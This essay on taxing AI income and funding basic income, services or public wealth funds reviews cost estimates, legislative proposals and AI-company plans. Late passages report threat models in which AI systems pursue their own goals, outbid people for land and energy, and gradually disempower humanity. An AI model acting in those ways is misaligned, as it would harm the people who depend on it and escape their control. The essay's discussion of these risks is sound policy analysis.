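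Tabarrok would provide part of the compensation by cutting taxes on wages and raising taxes on consumption. If workers receive 45 percent of GDP and do 45 percent of the spending, each dollar of tax shifted this way saves them a dollar in wage tax and costs them 45 cents in consumption tax, a gain of 55 cents. In practice they would probably gain less, since workers tend to spend more of their income than rich owners do. Federal payroll taxes now raise about 6 percent of GDP, but at today's rates they would raise only about 2.3 percent if the labour share fell to 22.9 percent. Abolishing them would then not cover the 5.3 percent of GDP that workers would need. Cutting wage taxes also wouldn't help people without wages, and Tabarrok accepts that unemployed people would need payments.

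### Could AI's profits pay for it?

Many proposals would fund the payments from AI profits. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to become to pay every American adult $12,000 a year from those profits. The payments would have cost about 11 percent of GDP in 2024. The calculation uses a task model in which machines can do 42 percent of tasks and no new tasks appear for people. It measures AI's capability as its productivity on the automatable tasks relative to automation before AI.

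Nayebi assumes that running AI costs 60 percent of what it earns and that the government collects 14.5 percent of the rest, the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits. AI would then need to be about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation. If the government collected a third of the rest instead, AI would need to be 3.2 times as productive. Each further increase in the government's share would lower this requirement by less, so Nayebi sees no need to nationalise the AI companies.

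Under these assumptions, 40 cents of every dollar AI earns remain after costs, and the government collects 5.8 cents of that. To raise 11 percent of GDP, AI would have to earn 190 percent of GDP, which is impossible because its earnings are part of GDP. Today's corporate tax could never fund this payment at these costs, however capable AI became. If the government collected a third of what remains after costs, AI would have to earn 83 percent of GDP, leaving only a sixth for workers and all other capital. Lower running costs would help, but even if they fell to 20 percent of AI's earnings, AI would still have to earn 95 percent of GDP at today's tax rate.

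This strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion, that what the government can collect matters as much as what AI can do. A smaller payment is more realistic. A payment worth 5 percent of GDP would require AI to earn about 86 percent of GDP at today's tax rate, or 38 percent at a tax rate of one third.

If a few companies dominate AI, they can charge their customers high prices and earn large profits for the government to tax. Policies that increase competition would lower both prices and the revenue from taxing those profits. People might then need a smaller payment, but the government would have to find the money elsewhere.

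### Which taxes would still work

Some economists see no need for a new tax system. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, considers it highly unlikely that AI will destroy the labour tax base (ITIF 2026). It expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology, and advises governments to help them do so instead of redesigning taxes to prepare for a loss that may never happen. The evidence so far fits this view. But a basic income would cost a great deal even if existing taxes kept raising revenue, and ITIF's argument fails if machines learn the new occupations as quickly as people do.

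Korinek and Lockwood study what happens in that case. They assume that AI and robots can do essentially all work, and they calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise, as a share of GDP:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

Here, s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. With an ε of 0.5, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay makes people work about 5 percent less. At a labour share of 60 percent, the formula gives a maximum of 46 percent of GDP. At a labour share of 10 percent, the maximum falls to 9.5 percent, and collecting it would take a 95 percent tax rate. That would pay for less than half of a basic income worth a fifth of GDP, with nothing left for schools or hospitals.

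#### Consumption

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces. A consumption tax falls on wages, profits and existing wealth when people spend them. It also leaves the reward for saving unchanged. Suppose a 50 percent sales tax applies every year and savings earn 10 percent. Someone with $150 can buy $100 worth of goods now, or wait a year and use $165 to buy $110 worth, which is the same 10 percent gain as without the tax. If the government instead took half of the return on savings, waiting would bring only 5 percent more, so people would save less and there would be less money to invest in machines.

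Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax replacing all present American taxes would have to be about 37.5 percent. By the same arithmetic, adding a basic income worth a fifth of GDP would raise the rate to 67.5 percent. If shops passed on the 30 percent tax that paid for the basic income, $18,000 would buy what $13,800 bought before.

A sudden switch to taxing spending would be hard on retired people, who had already paid income tax on their savings and would be taxed again when they spent them. High rates would also lead more people to buy and sell without telling the tax office, or to do for themselves what they used to pay for. Because of these limits, Korinek and Lockwood see a supporting role for taxes on capital income. A small tax on capital does little harm to investment and can reduce inequality considerably when a few people own most of the capital.

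#### Capital and land

The harm a capital tax does depends on the kind of income it takes. Suppose investors will build a data centre only if they can expect a return of 5 percent. If the government takes half of that return, they build fewer data centres, and output is lower. Wages are lower too, as long as people are still needed to work alongside the machines. Taxing economic rent does less harm. Economic rent is income from owning something scarce, above what it takes to keep that thing in use. A plot of land in central London stays where it is even if the government takes most of the income from its location.

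Land is the standard example of an asset that earns economic rent. Korinek and Lockwood add radio frequencies, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and perhaps unique datasets. A company's monopoly profits are also rent, but they are hard to tell apart from the reward for taking a risk. If investors back ten AI companies and nine fail, the tenth's huge profit may only just cover the losses on the other nine.

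A cash-flow tax could in theory raise money from returns above what investors need without discouraging investment. The government lets a company deduct its whole investment straight away. At a tax rate of 30 percent, a $100 investment then costs the company $70, and the company keeps 70 percent of the proceeds, so its rate of return is the same as without the tax. But this works only if the government also bears its share of the losses, which means making payments to companies that fail.

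Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the market value of large companies, paid in shares, and on the value of private land, paid in cash. Altman calculated that after a decade of growth the tax could provide each of 250 million American adults with about $13,500 a year. The total is $3.4 trillion, or roughly 11 percent of today's GDP, which is close to the payment in Nayebi's model.

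A tax on market value can raise money from a fast-growing company even if it may report little profit for years, and companies that pay the tax in shares don't need cash. But the tax doesn't distinguish ordinary returns from rent. At 2.5 percent, it takes half the return of an investment that earns 5 percent and only an eighth of the return of one that earns 20 percent. It therefore takes the largest share of returns from ordinary businesses, though exempting small companies would protect some of them.

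The land tax would do less damage to the economy but might cause more anger. If buyers of land expect a return of 5 percent, a yearly tax of 2.5 percent lowers what they will pay by about a third. Whoever owns the land when the law passes bears that loss, including most homeowners in the United States. Altman's estimate allowed for some fall in land values. He also warned that redistribution alone would not work if housing, health care and education kept getting more expensive.

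Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, would make the tax on company shares a form of insurance that starts only if an index of job disruption rises far enough. A legislature could pass the law today without burdening companies if the job losses never came. The index is the weak point, because economists would have to agree on how many job losses AI had caused while the companies facing the tax argued that it had caused few.

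#### Profits that move abroad

If one country taxes AI heavily on its own, companies may shift their profits elsewhere. A company can assign ownership of its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other branches pay the subsidiary royalties for using it. The profit is then recorded where the tax is low, even if all the customers and data centres are somewhere else. Nayebi therefore treats enforcement as part of the tax rate. A country with a 30 percent rate that loses half its tax base this way collects only 15 percent of the profits it meant to tax.

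Taxes on consumption and land are harder to escape, because consumption is taxed where people live and land can't move. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez) proposes a tax on AI that would work like a consumption tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and produce, and AI companies already charge many customers by the token. A surcharge at the point of sale would raise money in the country where people use the AI, even if the company hosts it elsewhere.

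Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes on consumers but would exempt businesses. A token tax on a person's chatbot use is an ordinary consumption tax. If a hospital had to pay the same tax on every scan that AI reads, it would use less AI, and health care would cost more than it needs to. However, the exemption would greatly reduce revenue, because AI replaces workers mainly inside businesses. Similarly, compute taxes, which fall on the ownership of AI chips and data centres, discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would use them mainly once AI systems control much of the economy.

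Some politicians want to discourage part of that investment. Alex Bores, a New York legislator then running for Congress, proposed an "AI dividend" in April 2026, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). A modest token tax and public stakes in the leading AI companies would help fund it. Bores would also change the tax code to make AI investment less attractive "when it leads to less work". These aims conflict, because a tax that keeps people at work raises less money for the dividend.

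#### When the owners stop spending

Even a consumption tax would raise little money if the owners of AI bought little. Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which most of what the machines earn is reinvested, either by a few people who already have everything they want or by AI systems pursuing their own goals. The government would then have to tax the capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves a smaller tree for later.

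In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people value something less for each year they must wait for it, commonly put at around 4 percent. If AI capital worth $100 billion grows to $120 billion in a year, the government takes $4.8 billion and leaves the rest to grow. Its revenue then rises by about 15 percent a year. If people are less willing to wait for future riches, the best rate is about 11 percent. The government would then take $13.2 billion in the first year, and its revenue would grow by about 7 percent a year.

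Korinek and Lockwood point out that governments could build such a tax on the corporate income tax, which already applies to legal entities that aren't people. But its base would have to change. Companies can currently deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts much of the ordinary return on investment, and in this economy the public needs to tax that return.

### An extreme case: *AI 2040*

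The largest dividend in any detailed plan comes from a cap on machines. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes what could follow if the United States and China agreed in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence. The scenario recommends this agreement, and its writers give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. The economic effects are their predictions of what would happen if governments did agree.

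In the scenario, countries limit how many AI chips and robots companies may build, and companies pay for permits. Under these limits, output can at most double each year, and it still grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033. Only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. The US government pays out most of the permit fees as a citizen's dividend, a payment to every citizen that rises and falls with the revenue that funds it.

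Published accounts differ on the size of the dividend. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* gives $45,000 per adult in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

The permit prices are high enough to fund a dividend of $45,000. The scenario allows 80 million robots in the United States in 2032, at around $200,000 per permit. Selling that many permits in one year would raise $16 trillion, or about $60,000 per adult, not counting any fees for chips.

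The later amounts are harder to explain. Three years of 85 percent growth would multiply output by 6.3, but a rise from $45,000 to $1 million multiplies the dividend by 22. If both figures use the same prices, the dividend's share of GDP would have to grow to about three and a half times its size in three years. The way the scenario measures a dollar may explain part of this gap. Astral Codex Ten explains that the dividend is pegged to computing power because most goods are becoming much cheaper, and that the amounts are adjusted for this extreme deflation. A million dollars measured this way could buy an enormous amount of computing but less housing than a million dollars buys now.

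The permits make machines more like land by fixing their supply. Investors can ordinarily make more chips and robots, so a tax on them reduces their number. Once governments have fixed the number, companies will bid up the price of a permit until it equals the extra profit from owning one more machine, and the government can collect that profit as rent. The drawback is that the cap makes the economy grow more slowly than it could. *AI 2040* accepts this because it considers unlimited growth too dangerous.

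Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks Plan A "gets a lot of economics wrong" (quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*). He objects to its assumptions that AI will spread through the economy extremely fast and that nearly all the profits will go to the companies developing it. He also doubts that those profits would survive the plan's own requirement that companies make their research public.

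His objection about speed is more damaging. If robots spread slowly, few companies will want permits, and the government will have little to pay out. Publishing the research might not hurt the dividend as much, because the fees depend on how scarce chips and robots are, and a company would still need a permit to run a model that everyone knew how to build. The fees also depend on the agreement between the two governments. If China let companies build as many robots as they liked, investors could build there instead, and the price of an American permit would fall.

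## Should people receive cash, services or a share of the capital?

A government that collects a fifth of GDP still has to decide what to give people. It could pay them cash, provide free housing and transport, or buy shares on their behalf. Benefits of equal value can differ greatly in how much control they give people, and in how much people lose if they make a mistake or AI companies do badly.

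### Cash

With a basic income, recipients decide how to use the money, and someone who wastes one month's payment receives another the next month. Borrowing against future payments is riskier, because a person could promise a lender ten years of them in return for a car and then have nothing to live on. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that governments might restrict such loans, just as Americans cannot legally borrow against their Social Security. That rule would also stop people from borrowing to pay for a training course.

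A negative income tax pays cash only to people whose income is below a certain level:

payment = guarantee − (withdrawal rate × income)

The guarantee is what someone with no income receives. The withdrawal rate is how much of the payment people lose for each extra dollar they earn. With a guarantee of $18,000 and a withdrawal rate of 20 percent, someone who earns $10,000 receives $16,000, and someone who earns $60,000 receives $6,000. The payment reaches zero at $90,000. If people above that level pay a 20 percent tax on the excess, everyone ends up with the same amount as under a basic income of $18,000 funded by a 20 percent tax. The government pays or collects only the difference, instead of paying everyone the full $18,000 and collecting the full tax.

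A higher withdrawal rate makes the scheme cheaper. At 50 percent, payments stop at an income of $36,000. Of the five people in the earlier example, only those who earn $10,000 and $30,000 would receive anything, and the net cost would fall from $34,000 to $16,000. But those two people would keep only half of each extra dollar they earned, so they would have less reason to work more.

A negative income tax also requires the tax office to know what people earn. Someone who loses her job in March needs the money in April, before she has filed a tax return. A basic income would arrive regardless of what she earned. The cost of a negative income tax, like the net cost of a basic income, would rise if AI left fewer people with wages.

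### Services and computing power

Universal basic services are necessities that the state provides for free. Trammell and Ho compare them to the Nordic welfare states, extended to food and housing. People can't gamble away a free flat or lose it to a lender, but they can choose only from what officials decide to provide.

Services can also protect people from rising prices. If everyone received $18,000 in cash and a city had too few flats, landlords could take much of the money in higher rents. A government that built flats instead would add to the supply. But officials have to guess what people want, and someone who would rather live in a van and travel gets little from a free flat.

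A grant of computing power, such as Sam Altman's "universal basic compute", gives everyone a certain amount of time on the machines that run AI. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning mention a similar idea, in which computing power becomes a public utility with a basic allocation for every citizen and organisation. They add that countries would have to cooperate despite competing for chips.

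A grant of computing would suit someone who wants to run a business with AI agents. Someone who needs to pay rent would have to sell the allocation, and its price may fall. If competition halved the price of computing, an allocation worth $18,000 would provide as much computing as before but sell for only $9,000. Someone given $18,000 in cash could choose how much of it to spend on computing.

### Capital

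Universal basic capital gives each person income-earning assets, such as shares in AI companies or in an index fund, which holds small stakes in many companies. Owners receive dividends and may vote at shareholders' meetings. Someone who sells the shares to pay off a debt loses the income for good, so Trammell and Ho note that a government might limit sales.

With a sovereign wealth fund, the state keeps the assets and managers choose the investments. Politicians decide whether to pay out the returns as cash, as in Alaska, or spend them on public services, as in Norway.

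Public ownership doesn't guarantee that people receive anything. The US government has made 30 investment deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, including stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, points out that the income goes back to the government without being set aside for any specific use, and sees no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people who lose work.

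| Scheme | Who decides how the resources are used? | What if someone spends or borrows badly? | What if AI profits fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | The recipient | Payments continue, unless a lender has a claim on them | Payments can stay the same if the government finds other revenue |
| Negative income tax | The recipient | As with a basic income | If incomes fall too, more people qualify just as revenue drops |
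| Universal basic services | Officials choose what to offer | The person keeps a home and health care | Services continue, but the government may cut their quality |
| Universal basic capital | Each owner, within any limits on selling | The owner may lose the capital and its income for good | Each owner's income falls, but by less if the shares cover many industries |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Managers choose investments, and politicians decide how to use the returns | The capital is safe, because individuals can't sell it | Returns fall, but by less if the fund invests widely |
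| Grant of computing power | The recipient, under the provider's terms | The person waits for the next allocation | The allocation may do as much work but sell for less |

### The same $18,000 in three forms

Denise, a hypothetical bookkeeper, loses her job to AI and receives benefits worth $18,000 a year. She wants to move in with her sister and spend $8,000 on a carpentry course.

If she receives cash, she can do both. If her carpentry business fails, she still receives next year's payment. If the profits of AI companies halve, her payment stays the same as long as the government can raise the money elsewhere. If their profits double, her payment rises only if the law ties it to output.

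If a person receives services, the government spends $11,000 a year on her flat, $5,000 on her food and $2,000 on her travel. She can't use the housing money for course fees, so the $18,000 in benefits may be worth only $9,000 to her. But she can't lose her home by running up debts. When AI profits fall, she still has the flat, though the city may put off repairs.

If she receives capital that returns 5 percent a year, she needs $360,000 to have an income of $18,000. She can sell $8,000 of shares to pay for the course, which lowers her income by $400 a year from then on. If she sells everything to back a friend's restaurant and it closes, she has no income at all. If all her shares are in AI companies and their dividends halve, she receives $9,000 a year. If only a quarter of her shares are in AI companies, she receives $15,750. If AI dividends double instead, she receives $36,000 with all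 her shares in AI companies and $22,500 with a quarter in them.

The three schemes give Denise the same amount each year, but the third costs far more to start. Her $360,000 share is four times American GDP per person, so no government could give everyone that much at once. Building up that much capital can take decades. Norway's fund, set up in 1990 to invest oil revenue, now holds more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman. At 5 percent, that would pay each Norwegian about $19,500 a year. A country that started saving only after people had lost their jobs would have to support them with cash or services while the capital built up.

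### Who controls the capital?

Trammell and Ho, economic researchers at the research group Epoch AI, argue that the proposals differ mainly in how much control they give people over capital. (They define AGI to include full robotics.) They rank five arrangements, from least control to most:

1. Philanthropic giving. The owners of robots pay everyone else voluntarily.
2. Basic income. Citizens can vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies.
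3. Sovereign wealth fund. The state can also vote as a shareholder, and it receives dividends even if a company moves abroad.
4. Universal basic capital. Citizens vote their own shares and receive the dividends directly.
5. Universal basic capital with kill switches. Citizens own particular machines and can direct them, shut them down or even destroy them.

Workers can now stop production by going on strike, and kill switches would give people without jobs a similar power. Trammell and Ho include kill switches to show how far the principle could go, and warn that switches that could destroy critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. Their ranking leaves out universal basic services. Tax-funded services would presumably give people about as much control over capital as a basic income does.

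The ranking reflects people's legal rights more than their influence. Denise's vote would make no difference in a company with hundreds of millions of shareholders, but a fund voting on behalf of all of them could replace the directors. Trammell and Ho accept that an active, democratically run fund might give citizens more say than shares of their own.

People who receive cash could use it to buy shares or a family farm, so the state needs a reason to buy capital for them. Trammell and Ho offer three. First, many people would save too little or invest badly, partly because they are used to being able to live on their wages. Second, if a few people controlled most of the machines, they might gain too much political power, so everyone has an interest in spreading ownership widely. Third, the state can do some things more easily than individuals can. Many private companies are open only to large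 investors, and a fund can vote on behalf of millions of small owners who would struggle to coordinate.

The case for a wealth fund is stronger than the case for individual ownership, even though individual ownership gives people more control. Bad saving habits are one reason to restrict sales of individual shares. Another is that rich buyers could otherwise end up with most of the capital again, which would concentrate power. But someone who can't sell her shares, and whose single vote has no effect, has little more than a citizen's dividend. A fund also saves money by investing on a large scale. The case for individual ownership is strongest for people who don't trust the government to run a fund.

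### Sharing ownership before AI takes the jobs

Predistribution means giving people access to income-earning resources early, so that less inequality develops and the government has less to correct with taxes and benefits. Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, fear that if a government waits for mass unemployment before acting, the owners of AI may be too powerful to tax.

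Huang and Manning describe two futures. In one, a few people own the machines and everyone else lives on a basic income, hoping that nobody cuts it. In the other, people already have computing power, AI tools and the skills to use them, and some run small businesses for a few hours a week while AI agents do most of the work. They write that a basic income could itself be predistribution if it came early enough for people to invest it in skills and technology.

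The philosopher John Rawls described a "property-owning democracy", where many people own productive assets and have a good education. He took the term from the economist James Meade. Rawls thought such a society more just than a welfare state that guarantees everyone a minimum but leaves most wealth, and the political influence that comes with it, with a few people.

Huang and Manning's main historical example is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans. They credit it with helping to create a large middle class, and homes bought after the war still benefit the buyers' descendants. They also suggest that a trucking company could give up some of its shares in return for permission to run driverless trucks, so that the drivers it replaced would own part of the company.

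The GI Bill is a better precedent for giving people assets than for training them. Education helped veterans earn more because employers needed skilled workers. If AI learns new jobs as quickly as people do, training may not lead to a wage, but a house or a share can still provide an income. Huang and Manning accept that people may not work if AI automates everything, but argue that people could still own AI assets, delegate work to AI or use it for unpaid projects.

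Predistribution also involves redistribution, because somebody has to give up the assets. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of shares. Predistribution changes the timing. Giving up five percent of a company costs its owners much less while the company is small, and the public then gains from its growth. But the public would also own shares in many companies that failed.

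### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give a public fund half of every large AI company. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each company would pay a tax in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, so its existing owners would then own half of it. Large companies that also have other businesses would first have to split off the AI part.

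Seven commissioners, no more than four of them from one party, would vote the shares and choose representatives for the companies' boards. The representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment as well as solvency, and could do so even when it went against the company's financial interests.

Each year the fund could pay out 5 percent of its market value, and Congress would divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares are worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, enough to pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The fund would have to be more than seventeen times as large to pay Denise's $18,000.

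Raising the cash may also be hard. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. If the fund sold none, the money would have to come from dividends, and private shareholders would receive half of those. The companies would therefore have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion, and some of the best-known AI companies are struggling to make any profit.

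The bill would make it harder for companies to raise money for investment. Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number, so a company that sold investors $10 billion of shares would need to turn that money into $20 billion of value before its existing private shareholders gained anything. Companies would probably borrow more or build less. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push work offshore.

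The public would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any loss in value. If AI shares fell by 50 percent, the payment of roughly $1,000 would fall to about $500. Sanders's office nevertheless argues that the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would not have paid for its shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue failing companies.

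Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. But Sanders's bill to do this is unlikely to become law, according to Mollenkamp (2026) in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

### What the AI companies propose

The Public Wealth Fund that OpenAI proposed in April 2026 would be less concentrated than Sanders's because it would also invest in companies that use AI. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide where the money would come from. Altman has since suggested that every leading AI company give a 5 percent stake to a public fund, according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. If all the companies in the Sanders bill did this, the fund would be worth about $700 billion at Sanders's valuation. An annual payout of 5 percent would give each American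 roughly $100.

In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that OpenAI's proposals mainly serve OpenAI. The company asks governments to subsidise access to AI and to speed up construction of the energy supply it needs. It also proposes audits and incident reports, though it had lobbied against SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required both. Salvaggio concedes that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state making the rules. Even so, this history is a reason not to give the company much credit until it supports an actual bill.

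Salvaggio also objects that the fund would link social programmes to the AI industry's success, and Futurism complains that it would tie people's wellbeing to the industry's booms and busts. Investing in many kinds of company would reduce the financial risk, but it would do less to reduce the political risk, because voters whose income rises with AI profits have a reason to oppose safety rules that lower those profits. Sanders's fund would create the same incentive, though its commissioners would have a legal duty to consider public safety.

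Anthropic links its proposals to the unemployment rate. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company describes three levels of disruption:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Let more people have existing investment accounts, and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies; training grants; wage insurance; incentives for firms to retain workers |
| About 10% | Larger unemployment insurance; help for particular industries and with basic needs; incentives to replace workers gradually |
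| Unprecedented | New taxes, and possibly a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or the sharing of company equity |

This plan avoids spending heavily on a problem that may never occur. But unemployment can stay moderate while owners receive most of the gains. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, owners receive nearly all the gains while unemployment is about 12 percent. Under the framework, the main response to that level of unemployment would be unemployment insurance. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages and the labour share, but apart from the investment accounts, its proposals for sharing ownership come last, the order Huang and Manning warn against.

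Sanders's bill cites Anthropic as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund. It quotes Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which lists such funds among several ideas from outside researchers and says these ideas are not necessarily the company's own positions.

Anthropic's public fund is a form of philanthropy. It would start with 5 percent of the company's shares, and the board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026). The money might go to charities or directly to "specific populations", such as workers who lose their jobs. Anthropic would wholly own the fund, but it promises not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

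Anthropic pledged at least 5 percent of its shares to a public-benefit fund as it was preparing to sell shares to the public and as hostility to AI was growing (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). With earlier pledges, about 20 percent of its shares would go to public benefit, but nobody outside the company could demand a payment or vote on how to use the money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

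Google DeepMind researchers have compared a wider range of policies in two separate papers, both called *Economic Policy for AGI*. Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies by how much they would increase people's welfare and agency, how well they would hold up in different scenarios and how feasible they are. The other paper uses an automated multi-agent method to assess 24 policies in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that hardly needs human labour. It recommends introducing policies in phases, starting with a negative income tax and adding targeted industrial policy.

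A negative income tax suits this approach, which the paper calls "least regret", because it costs little if AI displaces few people and expands automatically if it displaces many. But the tax gives people no share in AI companies, and a fixed guarantee would fall further behind owners' incomes as the economy grew unless politicians voted to raise it.

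## What would keep the payments coming if human labour were no longer needed?

A basic income, a free flat and a public wealth fund all depend on a government that goes on providing them. A legislature that votes for $18,000 a year can vote for $9,000 ten years later, and by then most recipients may have no wage to fall back on. Some critics expect such a cut even in a very rich economy. Their argument has four steps:

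1. Governments have treated citizens well partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials.
2. AI and robots could do this work and bring in the revenue instead.
3. A government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to treat them well.
4. It could then cut their income, or pay it only to people who obey.

The word "partly" in the first step matters because governments also face elections and courts, and some politicians want to do right by the public. If these are enough to protect people, the income is safe even when nobody needs their work.

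### Two versions of the argument

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring them money and can threaten their power. A government funded by income tax collects more when its citizens are productive, so it builds schools and roads. A technology company serves free meals because its programmers could leave for a competitor. Once AI does the work, neither expense brings a return. The name comes from the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

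Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always want human teachers, as people often reply, somebody still has to pay those teachers, and a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has less reason to do so. They would see it as a sign that the curse was taking hold if rich countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Norway gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia gets 75 percent. In 2022, corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The curse could take hold without wages falling. In Restrepo's model of the long run, workers earn at least as much as before AGI, but their share of income, and so of what a government can tax, shrinks towards zero.

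*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process that nobody has to plan. Companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, and governments automate their offices and armies to keep up with rival states. Each step makes sense to those who take it, but together they remove people from institutions that used to depend on them. The change matters most in the security forces. Soldiers and police officers come from the population and any of them may refuse an order, so a government that treats the population badly enough risks a mutiny. Autonomous weapons would give a government force without that risk, and AI surveillance could help it stop a protest before the crowd gathers.

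Redistribution could make people still weaker. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government depends on the citizens it taxes, and that this dependence reverses when citizens live on a share of AI profits. Suppose Denise, the bookkeeper who lost her job to AI, joins a protest, and an official suspends her $18,000 while he reviews her case. When she had a salary, she could have gone a few months without a government benefit. Now she can't pay her rent, and her neighbours will hesitate to join the next protest.

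Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. An income could then stop covering necessities even if nobody cut it. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could even end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. There is a case against relying on a basic income even without so bleak a forecast, since a government that only halved the payments would still break its promise.

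Both versions need an explanation of why voters would let this happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that elections could continue while mattering less and less. The disagreement is therefore about how much influence voting would give people who have no economic power.

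### How poor people got the vote

In nineteenth-century Europe, small elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites feared revolution and could not prevent one by promising money. The poor knew that an elite still in power could stop paying once the unrest passed. The vote was a more believable offer because it let the poor majority set taxes itself.

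An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. Poor people earn $10,000 a year, and the highest tax the economy can bear would raise this to $22,000. A revolution would leave them with $20,000 because of the destruction it causes. If they get the vote, they can count on $22,000 and have no reason to revolt. If the elite keeps power, it will pay only in years of unrest. If poor people expect unrest in half of all future years, they would average only about $16,000 a year under the elite, so they revolt. If they expect it in nine years out of ten, they would average almost $21,000, so they accept the elite's offer.

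The model therefore predicts that a poor majority always ready to revolt may receive benefits without power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party and an early welfare state but became a full democracy only in 1919. In Britain, where the threat came less often, the elite extended the vote. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." British taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927.

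Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, party competition and middle-class pressure probably contributed alongside fear of revolution, especially when women got the vote. They also found the American evidence more mixed. Still, Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands adopted democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and Germany, which fits their account.

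This history supports the AI argument less directly than it may seem. In the model, poor people win the vote because they can overthrow the government, whether or not it needs their work. They would become weaker if autonomous police and soldiers meant that nobody could threaten a revolution any more, but not simply by losing their jobs. Even then, people who already had the vote would keep their transfers, because the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away.

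The argument depends mostly on that assumption, and Acemoglu and Robinson's own history includes an exception. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and lost its democracy to Louis Napoleon's coup a year later. In a related model, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, the elite can mount coups and is more likely to do so in a very unequal society, where the majority votes for high taxes and the rich gain most from ending democracy. An economy in which nearly all income goes to the owners of machines would be very unequal before taxes. The leaders of a coup would also lose less by it if they didn't need other people's labour.

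### What oil states did with their citizens

Oil states provide the closest real test of the argument, because oil revenue lets a government fund itself without taxing its people. Some political scientists expected the rulers of these states to buy loyalty with generous welfare, while others expected them to keep the money and neglect everyone else, and each prediction has come true in some countries.

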